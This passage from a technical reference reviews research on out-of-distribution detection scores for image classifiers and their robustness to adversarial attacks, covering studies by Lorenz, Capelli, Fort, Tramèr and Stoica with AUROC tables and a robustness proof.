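ReAct caps activations, which works on the original network because in-distribution and out-of-distribution images produce different activation patterns in it. The newer training recipes changed those patterns. With TorchVision 2, the average feature vector was about a third as long as with the original recipe, and far more activations were close to zero.

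Shorter features do not necessarily contain less information, since multiplying them all by a constant would restore their length. The features of the TorchVision 2 network also varied across about twice as many effective directions as those of the original network. Some of the worse detection may therefore come from a poor match between score and features. The results for fDBD, which uses the distance from the features to the classifier's decision boundaries, support this. Its AUROC was on average only 0.022 lower on the other networks than on the original one, and GRAM's was 0.017 lower. Training an Oracle on each network could show how much information the newer recipes remove.

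The particular combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the score alone. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%. Outdated settings are unlikely to explain the poor combinations, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the scores that have adjustable settings. In a smaller check with four ViT-B/16 transformers, higher accuracy again did not bring better detection.

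Li and colleagues compared the MSP on 54 networks with different architectures and pretraining data, and found a more positive relationship between accuracy and OOD detection. More accurate networks generally detected OOD images better, although results on ImageNet-OOD varied more once accuracy reached about 75%. The AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes. Those networks had already learned from images of these classes, so their results don't show much about how well the MSP detects objects that are new to the encoder.

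## Adversarial inputs: weaknesses shared by classifier and score

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of overlap described in the previous section. If the attacker alters a photograph of a bear so that the network labels it "ape", the network may also compute features for it that are normal for an ape. A score that uses only those features then has nothing unusual to detect.

Test results depend heavily on whether the attack targets the detection score. A non-adaptive attack targets only the classifier, so any effect on the score is incidental, while an adaptive attack targets both. Most published results come from non-adaptive tests, including the high detection rates that Lee and colleagues reported for their Mahalanobis detector in 2018.

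### Sixteen scores against attacks on the classifier

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 scores from the OpenOOD benchmark on non-adaptive attacks. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T trained on all of ImageNet.

The four attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, projected gradient descent (PGD) and masked PGD. PGD is a stronger, multi-step version of FGSM, and masked PGD makes visible changes inside a small patch of the image. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD and DeepFool fooled the classifiers on almost every image, but FGSM fooled them on only 59% of CIFAR-10 images.

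The table shows AUROC for seven of the scores. The ImageNet results are for the ResNet-50.

| Score | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | PGD, ImageNet | FGSM, ImageNet | Masked PGD, ImageNet | DeepFool, ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 0.436 | 0.270 | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.222 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.106 | 0.638 |
| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.692 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.581 |
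| ViM | 0.568 | 0.428 | 0.052 | 0.713 | 0.245 | 0.599 |
| GRAM | 0.225 | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.597 | 0.044 | 0.550 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.900 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.510 | 0.651 |

Against PGD on ImageNet, 12 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.06, much worse than guessing, because the attacked images scored as more normal than nearly all the clean ones. A rule that flagged unusually normal scores would catch these images, but an attacker could avoid it by aiming for an ordinary level of confidence.

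Only the two Mahalanobis scores detected PGD well on all three datasets. Lorenz and colleagues describe both as partly able to detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on the ResNet-50, but in their results the plain score was close to guessing on FGSM, as was the relative score on masked PGD.

The plain score also failed on DeepFool, probably because DeepFool's smaller changes move the features less. Its success against PGD does not carry over to unattacked images, since it did poorly on ImageNet in the OpenOOD benchmark. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors rarely do well on both natural and adversarial changes.

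They also compared heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each prediction, before and after the attack. DeepFool left these maps almost unchanged for many images. This is consistent with the poor detection of DeepFool on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the MSP still detected it with an AUROC of 0.869.

### MACS and agreement between layers

An attack may change the final label while earlier layers still process the image much like others of its true class. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use such disagreements to look for errors, OOD inputs and adversarial examples with a single score. Their method, Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS), has five steps:

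1. At each chosen layer, shorten the vector $x$ that enters the layer, keeping the directions to which the layer's weights respond most strongly. This gives $v = Q^{\top}[x;\,1]$, where the columns of $Q$ are the leading right singular vectors of the matrix of weights and offsets.
2. Sort the shortened vectors of the training images into clusters with a mixture of Gaussians. For a new image, the mixture gives the probability $m_i$ that it belongs to cluster $i$.
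3. Convert these into class probabilities, $g_c = \sum_i U_{ci}\,m_i$, where $U_{ci}$ is the share of training images in cluster $i$ that have label $c$.
4. Put the results for all layers side by side in a matrix $G$, with a row for each class and a column for each layer.
5. Compare $G$ with $P$, the typical matrix for the predicted class, which comes from training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence:

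$$s = \frac{\sum_{c,\ell} P_{c\ell}\,G_{c\ell}}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

A low $s$ marks the input as suspicious. Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, and two layers. For dogs, the first layer typically gives probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, and the second gives 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary dog image with 0.7 and 0.3 at the first layer and 0.9 and 0.1 at the second scores 0.99. A cat image altered by an attacker might have the same values at the second layer but 0.1 and 0.9 at the first, which lowers its score to 0.69.

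MACS needs no examples of errors, OOD inputs or attacks. Capelli and colleagues choose the vector length and number of clusters so that each layer's estimate puts the true label among its top three as often as possible.

The method was tested on two networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a VGG16 with 77.0% accuracy and a ViT-B/16 with 86.6%. The table shows AUROC. Feature squeezing compares the network's output for an image with its outputs for filtered versions of the same image.

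| Inputs to detect | VGG16: MSP | VGG16: MACS | VGG16: feature squeezing | ViT: MSP | ViT: MACS | ViT: feature squeezing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
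| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Basic iterative attack | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In these tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool left the wrong class only slightly ahead of the right one, so the MSP was low and the attacks were easy to detect. The basic iterative attack and PGD made the network assign a high probability to the wrong class, and on the VGG16 the MSP detected them no better than chance.

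MACS was much better on the confident errors, but it was worse than the MSP at detecting ordinary misclassifications. On the VGG16, feature squeezing detected three of the four attacks better than MACS, but it added about 290 times the network's own running time, compared with 2.8 times for MACS.

Capelli and colleagues argue that methods using intermediate activations are by design more robust to attacks. Their results support this only for attacks on the classifier, because they tested no attack aimed at MACS.

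On the ViT-B/16, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector was again sensitive to its tuning data. Its AUROC on Places365 scenes was 0.99 when its regression was trained on other Places365 images, but 0.03 when the regression was trained on house numbers. In the second case, the detector almost always scored the scenes as more normal than the CIFAR-100 images. A single-layer version without a regression reached 0.97. On the VGG16, the multi-layer detector reached 0.99 with either training set.

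The single-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.56 against PGD on the VGG16. Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.842 on a ResNet-18 with the same dataset and limit on pixel changes. A score's performance against an attack on one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform on another.

Capelli and colleagues also compared the methods as a user would have to apply them, with one threshold for every kind of input. They set it to accept 95% of correctly classified images and averaged the acceptance rates over OOD, corrupted and attacked images. The average was 63% for the MSP and 60% for MACS on the VGG16, and 60% and 53% on the ViT. Some of the corrupted images may have been harmless, but MACS also accepted 73% of the PGD examples on the VGG16.

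### Attacks aimed at the score

Adaptive attacks can defeat scores that work very well on unattacked data. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Stanislav Fort tested a large vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. In each attack, he tried to make 128 OOD images look normal to the targeted score without changing any pixel value by more than 1/255. The last row of the table is for CLIP, which used the names of both the known and unknown classes.

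| Score | OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 0.972 | 0.432 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

Fort, who had helped develop the relative Mahalanobis score, found it clearly more robust than the plain score on CIFAR-10, but its advantage was much smaller on the house numbers. Averaging the relative scores of two networks helped further. The pair's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.786, while the AUROC of each network alone fell to about 0.69.

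These attacks altered images that Fort had enlarged from 32×32 to 384×384 pixels, which gave the attacker 144 times as many pixels to change. When the attacks could alter only the original small images, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell less, from 0.980 to 0.931. The larger drop on the enlarged images may be more relevant to systems that receive high-resolution photographs.

Attacks can also make a detector flag in-distribution (ID) images as out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* tested both kinds of attack on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8/255, the AUROC of the energy score was 0.032 when the attack raised the scores of OOD images and 0.208 when it lowered the scores of ID images.

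A secondary classifier is no safer simply because it is a separate model, as Metzen and colleagues found when they attacked theirs.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an altered image and recovering its correct label are closely linked tasks.

Consider a classifier combined with a detector, so that the system either returns a label or rejects the input. Call the system robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$, up to a distance $\epsilon$, if it meets two conditions:

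- It accepts the unaltered image $x$ and labels it $y$.
- For every altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either rejects the image or labels it $y$.

The first condition rules out a useless system that rejects everything.

Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier returns the system's label if the system accepts $\hat x$. Otherwise it searches for an accepted image $x'$ within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and returns the system's label for $x'$. If it finds none, it guesses.

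This classifier is correct whenever $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of an image $x$ on which the system is robust. The proof has three steps:

1. If the system accepts $\hat x$, its label must be $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the system rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds an accepted image, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts $x$.
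3. The search may return some other accepted image $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the system must label $x'$ correctly too.

If the original system is robust on 90% of images at distance $\epsilon$, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at distance $\epsilon/2$.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance is halved. Suppose the original image is at 0 and the system is robust up to 4. It labels values from −1 to 1 correctly, rejects other values up to 4 in either direction, and mislabels values beyond that. For an altered input at 2, the search covers 0 to 4, where the only values that aren't rejected are those from 0 to 1, which are labeled correctly. For an input at 3, it covers 1 to 5 and could return 4.5, which is mislabeled.

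The search would take far too long on real images, so the construction is not a practical defense. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data currently limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. For instance, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but robust accuracy on new images is much lower. Tramèr does not prove that more computation at test time is useless, so this step of his argument is based on experience.

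Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be combined with a detector to make a system that is robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently, so it may also reject unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust.

### What strong detection claims imply

If a defense detects or correctly classifies 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, then it can be turned into a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier of 2021 trained without extra data reached about 79%. Anyone who believes the detection result should be equally willing to believe that a 90% classifier exists.

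Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave separate error rates, he subtracted the classifier's errors, the false alarms and the missed attacks from 100%. This can count the same image more than once, so it tends to understate the claim. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was much more robust than any then available. Three of the methods appear earlier in this reference:

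| Detector | Data and size of change | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, Euclidean length 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

The original measurements may all be correct. Most of the papers tested fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats the results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack. His comparison makes it unlikely that the detectors would perform as well against such an attack. It would be especially surprising if a simple statistic on an ordinary frozen network achieved more than years of work on adversarial training has achieved.

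A detector can pass a test against an adaptive attack because the attack is weak. One detector in the survey had a miss rate of at most 5% on MNIST under adaptive attacks that could change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest digit of another class. A change that large could turn one digit into another, so the tested attack was almost certainly far from the strongest possible. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about defenses in general, that a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

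The theorem applies only to altered images that have a correct label, so it does not cover the difficulty of detecting altered OOD images, such as those in Fort's tests. It also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of patch size does not. The proof uses error rates at a fixed threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough to apply the theorem.

Detection can still be somewhat easier than classification at the same size of change. Tramèr compares two defenses with provable guarantees on CIFAR-10. For changes of size 8/255, the defense with a reject option is robust on 37% of images, compared with 33% for the ordinary classifier.

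### Smoothed scores

Averaging out small changes in the input can make a score harder to attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio do this in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (CVPR 2026 Findings). Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of each image, scores them all, and takes the median score $S_{\text{med}}$. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the attack should shift the median less than it shifts a single score.

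ROSS also uses the typical deviation of the 25 scores from their median, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, on the assumption that scores vary more around OOD images. With $S_{95}$ set so that 95% of held-out ID images have a higher median, the final score is

$$S = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

High values indicate normal inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. If $S_{95}$ is 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the median is 0.9, the score is 1.2 when the deviation is 0.05 and about 0.98 when it is 0.2.

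The bonus never moves an input across $S_{95}$, so if the threshold is set there to accept 95% of ID inputs, the median alone gives the same decisions. The assumption about stability also failed on larger problems. The deviation alone had an AUROC of 0.384 on ImageNet and 0.344 on CIFAR-100, so scores usually varied more around ID images. On both datasets, the full score was practically no better than the median.

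Smoothing improved detection under attack but worsened it on clean images. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for ROSS, with GEN as the underlying score, under attacks that try to make OOD images look in-distribution.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GEN without smoothing | – | 0.569 | 0.241 | 0.035 |
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
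| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. At an attack strength of 8/255, this raised the AUROC from almost zero to slightly better than guessing, but on CIFAR-100 the AUROC was still below 0.5.

These attacks targeted GEN, not the smoothed score. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255, attacking ROSS itself left the AUROC about 0.03 higher than attacking GEN did. Stoica and colleagues attribute this to noise making the gradients less precise. However, an attacker who targets ROSS can use any image available to one who targets GEN, so the strongest attack on ROSS cannot be weaker. The test therefore suggests that the attack was poorly optimized, and the figures in the table may overstate the method's robustness.

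The extra computation is less of an obstacle, because a graphics card can process the noisy copies together. The time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

### Attackers who do not target the detector

A detector that fails against an adaptive attack can still be useful. Some attackers will not know that it exists, and others may reuse images made to fool a different classifier. A non-adaptive test is a reasonable measure of protection against these attackers.

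Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for OOD detectors. The first uses strong standard attacks on a common dataset, the second adds larger networks and more realistic data, the third adds countermeasures, and the fourth adds adaptive attacks. They want every new detector tested on at least the first level, but they do not consider defense against adaptive attacks the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

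The case for this more modest goal depends on the attacker not knowing the score or the network. But post-hoc scores are published formulas, and organizations often apply them to publicly available networks. An attacker with the same network could compute the score, or a close approximation, without access to the deployed system.

An attack may evade a detector even if it doesn't take the detector into account. With a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified images on VGG16, feature squeezing missed 16% of examples from one such attack, Carlini-Wagner, and 67% from another, DeepFool.
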